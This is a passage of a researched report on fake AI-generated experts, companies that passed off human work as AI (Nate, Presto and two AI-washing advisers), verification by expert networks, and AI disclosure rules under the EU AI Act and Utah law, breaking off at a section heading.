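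Qwoted combines a human vetting team with software that flags suspicious accounts, such as those that pitch unusually often. In *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026), published in July, the company says it has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts for all three kinds of deception. It also reports at least 15 violations a day and says it bars 50 clients a day from signing up. Refused sign-ups alone would reach the hundreds within a week or two, so the bans are probably counted separately.

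One of the banned profiles was James Allen of Billpin, a finance expert whom CBS News, the New York Post and Business Insider had featured. Qwoted flagged the account for repeatedly submitting AI-generated text and for failing verification. The AI text alone would not have shown that Allen was invented. Allen did not answer Waugh's requests to confirm that he exists.

Qwoted also offered publicists and reporters a tool for detecting AI text. According to Simon, the people who used it were bad actors who kept revising their text until it scored 100% human. A passing score therefore doesn't show that an expert is real. The company has since restricted publicists' use of the tool.

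### Chatbots and avatars in expert networks

Expert networks charge investors, consultants and companies to talk to specialists, who earn a fee. An investor might pay to ask a former hospital manager how hospitals choose scanners. Unlike a newspaper reader, who gets only a quote, the investor can ask follow-up questions, so an impostor has to stay convincing for a whole conversation. LLMs make that easier, and an AI avatar, a computer-generated face and voice, could take the impostor's place on a video call.

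*Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, October 2026) reported that investors' demand for people who understand AI was attracting impostors. Expert networks were responding with more screening, identity checks and questions designed to expose avatars.

GLG, one of these networks, has a separate rule against each of the three deceptions. Its *Network Member Code of Conduct* bars experts from relying on AI-generated content in calls, surveys and written answers, except for AI built into GLG's own systems. It also bars them from taking projects outside their expertise and from creating inauthentic profiles.

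GLG checks applicants' identities with software from a company called Persona. Applicants who seem low-risk face few checks, while those who apply unprompted must confirm their login in two ways, scan an identity document and take a selfie. Persona's *GLG seamlessly verifies experts globally for its insights network* reports that suspicious incidents fell by 90% within a year. Persona, which sells the software, doesn't define these incidents or say how many there were. It also concedes that identity fraud at GLG was never rampant, so the fall may represent few cases.

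The selfie ties an applicant to a document, but doesn't show that she knows anything about hospital scanners. To check her knowledge, GLG relies on screening questions, which also cover conflicts of interest. Another network, OnFrontiers, compares the expert's work history with LinkedIn and asks industry-specific questions at registration. An applicant who answers in writing could get help from an LLM, so a live conversation with someone who knows the subject is a better test. Persona mentions an event in Asia where audience members recognised that a speaker was not who he claimed to be.

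Some networks now sell interviews without a human interviewer. According to GLG's *AI-Moderated Calls*, its AI interviewer asks follow-ups but works through the whole list of questions even if the expert seems a poor fit. The client gets a recording and a transcript, and may get a credit if the call was useless. AlphaSense's *AI Led Expert Calls FAQs* explains that its AI agent phones the expert directly and the client cannot listen in. If an impostor reads out a chatbot's answers on such a call, nobody who knows the subject is listening at the time. The client might still spot the problem in the transcript, but LLMs are good at producing fluent answers.

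### Why each relayer relies on the previous one

A journalist who spends an hour checking whether an expert is real may lose the story to a faster reporter. NeoMam's managing director, Alex Cassidy, argues that unrealistic deadlines discourage such checks. Waugh first thought AI was the main problem but came to blame newsrooms as well, where junior reporters may have to produce ten stories a day.

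Someone who relays advice can also misunderstand what the previous relayer checked. ResponseSource told Waugh that it verifies that its clients are legitimate organisations and has moderators verify every request. On such a platform, the client may be a marketing agency, and a request is a journalist's question. Neither check establishes that the agency's expert exists, though a busy reporter could easily assume that the platform had checked this. In *Invisible Trust Markers*, McIntosh (2026) describes this habit of treating a credential or a familiar format as a sign that someone has already done the vetting.

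More invented experts reach readers when reporters and editors rely on a platform's check instead of doing their own. Suppose agencies submit 100 invented experts, and a platform, a reporter and an editor would each catch half of those they checked. If all three check independently, about 13 fake experts reach readers. If the reporter and the editor rely on the platform's check, 50 do.

Publication then makes later checks less useful. A reporter who searches for Nicolaou finds articles in Forbes and Glamour and may take them as evidence that she is real. Similarly, *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) reports that fabricated online identities helped make an alleged fraudster look like a real financial adviser in AI search results.

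Reach, which publishes the Mirror, has responded with a directory of trusted publicity agencies. The directory saves reporters time, but they still depend on the agencies' own checks. Reach's chief content officer, David Higgerson, acknowledges that some established and previously trusted agencies have recently sent out fake quotes.

### What identity checks cost honest experts

GLG worried that doctors and executives would refuse to prove their identity, but says that most completed the check on the first attempt and that it takes less than three minutes. Jason Howard, chief legal officer of Dialectica, another network that uses Persona, says that every extra step risks losing experts. But Persona reports that more experts complete its check than completed the slower manual one. These accounts come from advertising for the checks, which is unlikely to include much about people who gave up.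 Experts must also trust an outside company with copies of their identity documents.

A wrongly rejected expert loses work or publicity, and the platform may never learn of its mistake. Pressflow, a British request platform, had 37 people sign up within a few hours and turned away 25 of them because it doubted they were genuine. Waugh doesn't report how many of the 25 were later shown to be fake.

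Editors are also asking freelance journalists for more proof of identity, because impostors have begun to sell articles under real journalists' names. In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) reports hearing at a conference that the journal Science now insists on a video call with every journalist. Other editors described asking people to touch their faces and show the back of their monitor, to rule out an AI filter. Looi, who is also an editor, plans to ask journalists for confirmation through a channel other than email and let them choose which. This is less intrusive, though it proves little if the editor calls a phone number given in the suspicious email.

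*The fake expert problem has a solution* argues that real experts should make themselves easy to find and verify. That advice suits people with time for self-promotion. A good plumber may have no online profile, and a therapist may avoid social media so that patients cannot look her up. Meanwhile, a fraudster can easily imitate the signs of a trustworthy LinkedIn page, as Indicator's *I’ve gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed* explains. A three-minute document check is probably fairer to the plumber than a search for his online reputation, but the reporter would still have to ask him questions to check that he knows his trade.

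## Human work sold or taken as AI

Some of the apparently human experts that Press Gazette investigated may have been little more than software and a set of generated portraits. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, by contrast, the participant thinks she is using a computer program, but a hidden person produces some or all of its answers.

### A hidden person as a research method

Around 1980 John F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, was developing a calendar program that would take instructions in ordinary English. He needed to know what people would type to such a program, but they couldn't use it until it existed. So in the early sessions he hid behind a curtain, looked up every entry and wrote every reply himself. He then added software for the kinds of request he had seen and did less in each round, until the program could run without him. The method is called Wizard of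 Oz, after L. Frank Baum's novel, in which an ordinary man behind a curtain pretends to be a wizard.

Participants in these experiments don't always know about the hidden person. When they don't, researchers normally tell them afterwards and describe the arrangement when they publish. Nobody buys the program believing that it already works.

A company can also use the method honestly. To find out whether people would use an automated shopping service, it can have staff place the orders for a few months before paying for the software. The test becomes a harmful deception when the company takes money or private information from someone who would have refused if they had known that staff were placing the orders.

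### Two investment advisers without the AI they advertised

Exaggerating a product's use of AI is called AI washing, after "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, announced its first two AI washing cases in March 2024.

One of the SEC's "AI washing" cases was against Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) reports that Delphia began claiming in August 2019 that it used machine learning to analyse data its clients shared and to choose investments. Its website later said that its AI learned from client data and could foresee "which companies and trends are about to make it big". Delphia admitted during an SEC examination in 2021 that it had no such algorithm. It corrected some statements and then made new false ones, according to O'Melveny's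 *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*. The claim about predicting trends stayed on the website until August 2023.

The other firm, Global Predictions of San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC (2024) found that both statements were false and that the firm had advertised a tax-reduction service it did not offer.

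Neither firm is known to have hidden a person behind its supposed AI. According to Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update* (2024), the SEC's position was that neither had developed the promised algorithm or used one to give advice. A client who believed that AI was choosing her investments was mistaken, but the SEC's announcement does not specify whether an analyst, a simple formula or something else was choosing them. Delphia's clients had also shared their data for an algorithm that did not exist.

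### Nate's "purchasing assistants"

Nate, a New York start-up, had hidden workers, according to the SEC and federal prosecutors. Its app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with one tap. When a user pressed "buy" on a pair of trainers, AI was supposed to select the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, gave investors a presentation describing it as "able to transact online without human intervention".

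The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that in February 2020 people, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were completing virtually all of the orders by hand. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Saniger used hundreds of these "purchasing assistants". He had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising about $34 million, an employee confirmed to him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

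At least one investor had tried to check before it put in $4 million. One of its employees successfully bought something through the app, which showed that Nate could deliver an order but not whether software or a quick worker had placed it. The employee also asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers.

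The SEC alleges that Saniger prepared for such tests. Engineers had to stand by during demonstrations to make sure that purchases went through, and they had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders promptly. An investor might have got round the list by placing several orders from an unfamiliar address and comparing the times with the 10-second average that Saniger had claimed to another investor. A person would have needed much longer than that to complete an order.

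Late in 2021 Nate began to complete many orders with bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been trained to handle. Saniger had dismissed such programs as "dumb bots". In June 2022 The Information, a technology publication, questioned Nate's use of AI. The company could not raise more money and closed in January 2023. Investors had paid more than $42 million for its shares and lost almost all of it, while Saniger had sold $3 million of his own shares. He denies the charges, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

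### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice, which took orders at the drive-through. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that it eliminated "human order taking". The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) explains how the version that Presto had built itself really worked:

1. The customer spoke, and software turned the words into text.
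2. A worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software turned the confirmation into speech for the customer.

In this version, a worker entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, a worker entered about 70% of orders. The customer heard only a machine, even when a person had entered the order. Corti and Gillespie's echoborg was the reverse, a person who spoke a program's words.

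Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. In December 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto said the average for its own technology was 85% and that only some restaurants reached 95%. At an average restaurant with the original version, then, the restaurant's staff did not intervene in 85 of every 100 orders, but an off-site worker entered all 100.

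A restaurant owner can use the 85% figure to judge how much of her staff's time the system saves. But an investor wants to know whether Presto can serve more restaurants without hiring more workers, and by that measure the original version's rate was zero. An analyst who covered the company's shares had thought the published rates counted only work done without any human help. In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

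Presto had also misled investors about the software. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, but Presto called it "our technology" in its filings.

### How the law treated the four companies

| Company | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Investment Advisers Act, including a rule against untrue advertising | Settled in March 2024 with a censure and a $225,000 penalty |
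| Global Predictions | The same act and rule | Settled in March 2024 with a censure and a $175,000 penalty |
| Presto | Misleading statements in selling securities, for which negligence is enough, and failures in reporting to investors | Settled in January 2025 with an order not to repeat the violations and no fine |
| Nate (its founder) | Civil securities fraud, and criminal charges of securities fraud and wire fraud | Founder pleaded not guilty, and both cases were in their early stages in June 2026 |

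The three companies that settled neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Presto had already sold its assets to an investment group (Mira, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, 2025), and the business continued privately as Presto Phoenix. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Each criminal charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

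White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts the charges against Saniger with an SEC settlement a few months earlier, evidently Presto's, which involved similar facts but only negligence and no fine. The law firm sees growing confidence among prosecutors. But Saniger, unlike Presto, is also accused of staging demonstrations and hiding the automation rate from most of his staff. Presto's executives knew their figures could mislead, but the company corrected its filings during the investigation, and the SEC took its poor finances into account.

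None of these cases required a law about AI. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) compares them with the case against Theranos, the blood-testing company that the SEC accused of running most samples on other manufacturers' machines. The law firm describes Saniger's case as the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial, so it may show how much a company can exaggerate before it commits fraud. The criminal court had scheduled a conference for 5 November 2026. In August, Holland & Knight (2026) still listed misleading demonstrations among the practices most likely to lead to enforcement.

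These laws protected investors and the advisers' clients. Nobody charged Saniger with deceiving the people who bought trainers, or Presto with deceiving drivers who ordered burgers.

### People taken for machines without anyone claiming it

Some call-centre workers cough and giggle to prove that they are human, although their employers never claimed they were AI. Readers also suspect writers' work of being AI-generated, and detectors can wrongly label it as AI, as one did with Rob Archer's column.

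Clinicians who write to patients as part of their job can mistake a doctor's reply for AI. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) gave 49 doctors and other clinicians 20 patient messages, each with a reply. GPT-3.5 had written ten of the replies and doctors had written the other ten. The clinicians correctly identified 73% of GPT-3.5's replies, but they mistook half of the doctors' replies for AI.

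On average, then, a clinician attributed 7.3 of GPT-3.5's replies and 5 of the doctors' to AI, so about 41% of those attributions were wrong. The share would be higher where AI-written replies are rarer. If GPT-3.5 had written only two of the 20 replies and the clinicians had judged the same way, they would have attributed about 10.5 replies to AI and been wrong about 9 of them, or 86%. They would probably be less suspicious, though, if they knew AI replies were rare.

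The result may also depend on these messages. Ten genuine replies are a small sample, and the researchers told GPT-3.5 to be brief, which left few clues. Patients might guess differently from clinicians. In the survey of 392 Americans that Hu and colleagues review, people recognised AI and human replies about equally well.

A warm tone seems to make some readers think a person wrote the message. Hu and colleagues describe a urology study with only five volunteers, who often credited the more empathetic replies to people even when a chatbot had written them. If other patients reason the same way, a busy doctor who writes "Stop the tablets and see me on Monday" is more likely to be taken for software than an LLM that begins by saying how worrying the symptoms must be.

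### What the mistake costs

The harm is clearest when people overestimate what automation can do. Nate's investors lost tens of millions of dollars. Someone who heard in 2021 that an app could shop by itself might also have been misled into expecting clerical jobs of this kind to disappear, when Nate was using hundreds of people to do them. Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, said that such deception also draws money away from legitimate start-ups and makes investors doubt real breakthroughs, which is plausible, though he gave no figures.

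The recipient may also expect the wrong kinds of mistake. A shopper who thinks software chose her shoe size might look for a fault in her settings when a tired worker had clicked on the wrong box. The labelling experiments offer little evidence of this effect, because researchers mostly asked people what they thought of a text and did not record which kinds of error they expected. One benefit may be that people read human work more critically when they think it is AI. Nahar and colleagues found that readers noticed more fallacies in comments labelled "AI" than in the same comments labelled "human".

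Privacy is a more serious concern. The student in Pal and colleagues' paper consulted AI because nobody would judge the questions. Someone with that attitude may tell a supposed chatbot about a debt, an affair or an illness, and so reveal it to a stranger if a person is typing the replies. Nate's workers completed purchases by hand, so they presumably saw what people were buying and where they lived. Some customers might have objected to this, especially if they were buying something private such as a pregnancy test. Prosecutors say the app's users believed automation was doing this work. The charges concern what Saniger told investors, and neither the SEC nor the prosecutors say whether any worker misused shoppers' details.

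A hidden operator reads every message as it arrives, and might recognise the user. A real chatbot isn't necessarily private either, since the company may store the conversation and let staff read it later. An operator could also help unexpectedly, for example by noticing that someone is in danger, but the user might still have preferred to choose who read her messages.

Workers lose credit and courtesy when people take them for AI. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, advice written by people scored slightly lower when it was labelled as AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The call-centre interviews describe callers who shout at workers because they take them for machines. The interviews don't measure how often this happens, and some of those callers would probably shout anyway. Callers also lose out when they hang up on the person who could have solved their problem.

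At Nate the contractors' work was credited to neural networks, which was the purpose of hiding them.

### Whether the law should require notice of a human

Disclosure laws usually address cases where people mistake AI for a human. California's AB 3030 requires a notice when AI writes to a patient about her health. If a clinic offered a "chatbot" that was really a nurse typing, this requirement would not apply, and the patient would not learn from the missing notice that a person was replying.

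Privacy is the best argument for requiring companies to tell users that a human may be involved. People can decide what to reveal only if they know who is reading, and unlike investors, they can't demand to see a company's automation figures. Notice would also make it harder for a company to hide its human workers from everyone else. If Nate had told its users that people might complete their purchases, an investor trying the app would have seen the notice too.

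Requiring a notice of human authorship on every message a person writes would be excessive. Zhu and Molnar's readers already assumed that a person had written an ordinary email, so telling them would add little. The label "human" can also make readers less critical of bad arguments. People may doubt even a truthful notice, as many participants did in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. An honest notice is hard to tell from a false one because a chatbot can also be made to say that it is human.

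Services that mix human and AI work would find it difficult to follow a law that required a separate label for each order. Presto's pilot used a worker for about 70% of orders, and the company could not always know in advance which ones. Some users might also withhold information that a service needs to help them if they knew a person would see it, but that is a weak reason for deceiving them about who receives it.

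A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would apply only when a service presents itself as automated and a person may read or write the messages during the conversation. American securities law already gives investors similar protection. A company that sells shares may not leave out a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading, so once Presto had described its orders as automated, it had to disclose the workers who entered them.

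The notice would not have to name the worker, which matters to people who already deal with angry callers. "A person may read or answer your messages" would be enough, and true whether the worker handled 70% of them or all. Researchers who run Wizard of Oz experiments would need an exception, since the notice would spoil their results. They could instead tell participants at the end and let them withdraw what they had typed.

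## The European Union's disclosure rules and where they stop

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies that offer AI systems in the European Union to make sure people know when they are talking to one. It also requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and organisations that use AI to label certain images, recordings and texts. The Act has no matching requirement to tell people when a supposed chatbot is really a person. Article 50 also does little for someone who receives AI advice through another person, as the patient with the ibuprofen question did.

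### Providers, deployers and their duties

The AI Act gives each duty to either a provider or a deployer, though one organisation can be both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into use under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and so is a city council of the chatbot it builds for its own website. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, such as a newspaper whose editors use an LLM to summarise articles.

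The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) narrow the second group. When an employee uses AI at work, the employer is the deployer. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. A platform that only distributes other people's AI content isn't one either. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

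| Duty under Article 50 | Who must act | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them by their biometric data | Deployer | Some police uses |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter rules for art, fiction and satire |
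| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review, with someone responsible for publication |

A chatbot's provider must ensure that users are told it is an AI system by the first interaction at the latest. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health, legal and financial advice. The provider must also design the system to identify itself as AI when asked. Researchers can conceal an AI system's identity in an experiment, because the AI Act excludes systems that serve only scientific research.

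The provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants this exception to apply only where almost no doubt remains. A coding assistant available only to professional programmers and a diagnostic system used only by trained health professionals both qualify. A help-desk chatbot open to the public does not, since some customers may think a person is writing the replies.

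Providers must also mark AI output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or a signed record. The Commission counts translation as standard editing, so a translated text needs no mark, but an AI-written summary does. Anthropic also watermarks Claude's translations, which is more than it has to do. The Commission expects providers to make detection available to anyone who may be exposed to the content, which would include a patient reading a message from her clinic. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to fall short of this, since they offer their text detectors only to selected groups.

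A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, places, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing people" to include realistic people who could plausibly exist. A company that publishes an AI portrait of an invented art therapist as a photo of its expert must label it if the portrait is intended for readers in the EU. The label has to be visible, so a watermark that only software can read is not enough. A newspaper that only reprints the portrait is not a deployer and has no duty under Article 50 to label it.

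### Dates, fines and the Code of Practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with one delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. Deployers got no delay, so if an LLM wrote a public-interest text in July and a company first published it in September, the company had to label it unless the human-review exemption applied.

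The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain.

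The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found on 8 July that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed that finding the next day. The Code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system.

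Companies that sign the Code can demonstrate compliance by following it, and the authorities will focus on checking whether they do. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. But Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the act. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* (2026) predicts that national authorities will follow the guidelines closely in the meantime.

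### What counts as direct interaction

The duty to tell people about AI applies only if the system is meant to interact with them directly. The European Commission interprets this in paragraph 30 of the guidelines to mean that the AI system itself communicates with the person. It excludes customer-service workers who use AI tools to help them write to customers, and AI output that reaches someone through "another person disseminating the content".

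If the clinic in the ibuprofen example were in the EU, Article 50 would not require anyone to tell the patient about the LLM, because the doctor sent her the message. California's AB 3030 would not require it either, but only because it exempts reviewed messages, whereas in the EU the duty never arises.

This limit may have a practical reason, which is that the duty falls on providers. A provider can build a notice into its chatbot but can't control what a doctor copies into an email. The doctor's employer, as the deployer, could control that, but Article 50 requires deployers to label only deepfakes and certain published texts.

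A company might try to exploit this limit by having a worker approve every message its chatbot writes. Under the guidelines, "the mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" must not be used to avoid the duty. A service that mixes AI and human replies must identify the AI ones, unless they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". For a reply to be exempt, a person must therefore both check it and be the one the customer is mainly dealing with. A worker who approves 400 replies an hour has nine seconds for each and would struggle to meet either condition.

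The Commission does not define "properly reviewed" in that paragraph. It defines human review in detail for published text but does not apply that definition to private messages, though an authority could.

Paragraph 31 deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. They must disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a traveller's agent emails a hotel to ask for a refund, it should tell the receptionist that it is AI and which guest it represents. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people should design it to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This also applies when several agents work together and only one of them contacts a person.

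The agent should also identify itself to its own user at the start of each new interaction and at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or relies on another AI system's output.

Under the EU's rules, an AI agent that passes on advice has to disclose more than a person who does. If an agent passes an LLM's advice to a customer, the customer must be told that she is dealing with AI, but an employee who passes on the same advice need not mention AI. The agent's disclosure can also mislead people about where the advice came from. If an agent forwards a doctor's own advice, it must identify itself as AI, and the patient could easily conclude that the advice came from AI too.

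### The human-review exemption for published text

A deployer must label AI text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission considers a text published if a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice, health, consumer safety and any economic or scientific development that people might debate. The rule covers a newspaper website's AI-written summary of a town council's decision and an AI-written article comparing diets for people with a particular disease. It does not cover private letters, internal company texts or a consultant's advice to a client.

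The label is unnecessary if the text meets two conditions. The first is human review or editorial control. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. It is not enough to check the spelling, have an editorial policy, have another AI system review the text or give it cursory approval.

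The second condition is that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The responsible party could be an editor, an editorial board or the publishing company. Readers should be able to find its name and contact details easily, for example in a website's legal notice.

The exemption ends if AI makes a substantive change after the review. Suppose an editor checks and approves a 900-word article on vaccines, then has an LLM cut it to 600 words. The shorter version needs a label, even though a person checked every fact in the longer one. The editor could presumably avoid the label by reviewing the new version as thoroughly as the old one.

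This standard is much stricter than California's, which doesn't define "read and reviewed". But readers of a published text cannot tell whether anyone met it. An unlabelled article may be a journalist's work, an LLM's work that an editor checked carefully, or an LLM's work that should have been labelled.

### Three chains under the rules

Suppose a phone company's chatbot tells a customer that she can leave her contract early for free. Under Article 50, the chatbot's provider must make sure she knows from the start that she is talking to AI, and must mark the text as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. The phone company is the provider if it had the chatbot developed and runs it under its own name. If it uses another firm's chatbot unchanged under that firm's name, the other firm is the provider, and Article 50 gives the phone company no separate duty to tell the customer she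 is talking to AI.

If a worker takes over the chat and writes the replies with AI suggestions, Article 50 doesn't require an AI notice on those replies. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the customer that a person has taken over, so she may still think she is talking to the chatbot.

In the second chain, an employee of a pension adviser asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a client should move her savings, and pastes the answer into an email under his own name. The chatbot's provider must make sure the employee knows he is using AI, and must mark the answer. A watermark may survive the pasting, but the client won't see it. The pension adviser is the deployer, but it doesn't have to label the email because a private message is not a publication. Article 50 therefore doesn't require anyone to tell the client that the advice came from AI.

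This is probably true even if the employee never read the answer. The Commission excludes AI output that another person passes on, and does not require that person to have checked it. Its requirement of proper review applies to services that blend AI and human replies. If the firm had an LLM answer every client through its website, and staff approved the answers without reading them, an authority could reasonably decide that clients were dealing directly with AI. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to one pasted answer.

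Consumer law might still help the client. The guidelines mention an EU directive that prohibits misleading people about the main characteristics of a service. A firm that advertises personal advice from its specialists and sends clients unread chatbot answers could violate the directive, whatever Article 50 requires.

The third chain is like the Deloitte case, but set in the EU. A ministry hires a consultancy to review a welfare system, the consultancy has an LLM draft much of the report, and the ministry publishes the report on its website. The consultancy is a deployer because it decided to use the LLM. It does not have to label the report it sends to the ministry, because advice to a client is not a publication. The published report informs the public about a public service, so the labelling duty applies unless the report qualifies for the human-review exemption.

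The duty most likely falls on the consultancy. If the ministry let the consultancy decide whether and how to use AI, it would not be a deployer, like the company that orders an advertisement from an agency. The European Commission expects deployers to take reasonable steps to make sure their labels reach the audience, for example through contracts with whoever distributes the content, so the consultancy could label the report and require the ministry to keep the label. If the ministry had decided what the consultancy should use AI for and how, it might be a deployer too. It would certainly become one if its own staff had an LLM rewrite the summary before publication.

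The report could go unlabelled only if someone with relevant knowledge checked its substance and the ministry or the consultancy accepted editorial responsibility for it. A report that cites invented books would have trouble qualifying, because the check must at least cover the facts. However, the public might not learn that the exemption did not apply until someone looked up the books, as happened in Australia.

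### High-risk systems that help to make decisions

The AI Act also requires disclosure to some people who never deal with the AI system themselves. Under paragraph 11 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems for uses listed in the act's Annex III must tell people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. These uses include assessing job applicants and people's creditworthiness.

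Suppose a bank employee reads an AI system's assessment of a loan applicant, agrees with it and signs a letter refusing the loan. Article 26(11) would require the bank to mention AI, although Article 50 would not, because the applicant dealt only with the employee. Article 26(11) has no exemption for human review, and *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, confirms that it applies where the AI only supports the decision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) advises deployers to state the system's purpose and the type of decision it makes.

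This fills only part of the gap. Annex III does not list general pension advice, consultancy reports or answers to patients about painkillers. Even a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk of harm and its provider documents why. And Article 26(11) entitles the applicant to know only that the bank used AI, not what the system recommended or whether the employee thought about it before agreeing.

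The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed it from 2 August 2026. Summaries of Article 26 also give 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, but that date does not affect this duty, because paragraph 11 covers only the uses in Annex III.

Many older systems will remain exempt after that. If a system is on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Union counts all copies of the same model together, so a bank could buy an unchanged old model in 2029 and use it without telling loan applicants. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, people who are refused a benefit by a government office on the advice of an older system may have no right to be told that it was used.

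### Utah's duty to answer when asked

The American state of Utah relies more on the recipient to ask. Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the state amended in 2026, a business that uses AI to talk to a consumer about a purchase has to disclose this only if the consumer asks, and the question must be "clear and unambiguous". "Am I talking to a person?" would probably qualify, but a remark such as "You're very quick!" would not.

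People in licensed or state-certified occupations have a stricter duty: they must disclose AI without being asked when a client's interaction with it is high-risk. This includes giving the AI health, financial or biometric data, or receiving personal advice, such as medical or legal advice, that the client could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. The notice must come before a written exchange or at the start of a spoken one. By contrast, a building contractor whose AI program helps a client choose window shades probably doesn't have to give notice, according to Knobbe Martens' *Utah SB 226 Compliance Chart* (2025).

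The Utah Legislature (2024) originally required these occupations to disclose any AI that interacted with their clients. A 2025 amendment limited this requirement to high-risk interactions. According to Alston & Bird, the duty to answer questions had also covered dealings between businesses, but the amendment limited it to consumer transactions.

In Utah, a business or professional can avoid enforcement if the AI clearly identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout. A doctor who doesn't tell his patient about the AI is therefore safe if his chatbot does. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes this safe harbour as the default way for organisations to operate. Many Utah chatbots may therefore give much the same notice as European ones. Utah's penalties are far smaller, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

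| Situation | Article 50 or 26(11) in the EU | Utah's law |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot answers a customer | Notice by the first interaction | Notice if she clearly asks |
| A doctor's chatbot gives a patient medical advice | Notice by the first interaction, probably with reminders | Notice before or at the start |
| A doctor reviews an AI draft and sends it to a patient | No notice | No notice |
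| A bank employee refuses a loan after reading an AI assessment | Notice from 2 December 2027, except for many older systems | No notice |

Utah's law excludes the reviewed draft because the patient is not interacting with the AI. The law also defines generative AI as a system that produces its output "with limited or no human oversight", so if a doctor checks every draft, the software may not count as generative AI.

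A duty to answer questions helps only people who already have doubts. Consumers who assume that a fluent chatbot is a person, much as Zhu and Molnar's readers assumed that a person had written an email, have no reason to ask.

### Whether reviewed advice should be exempt

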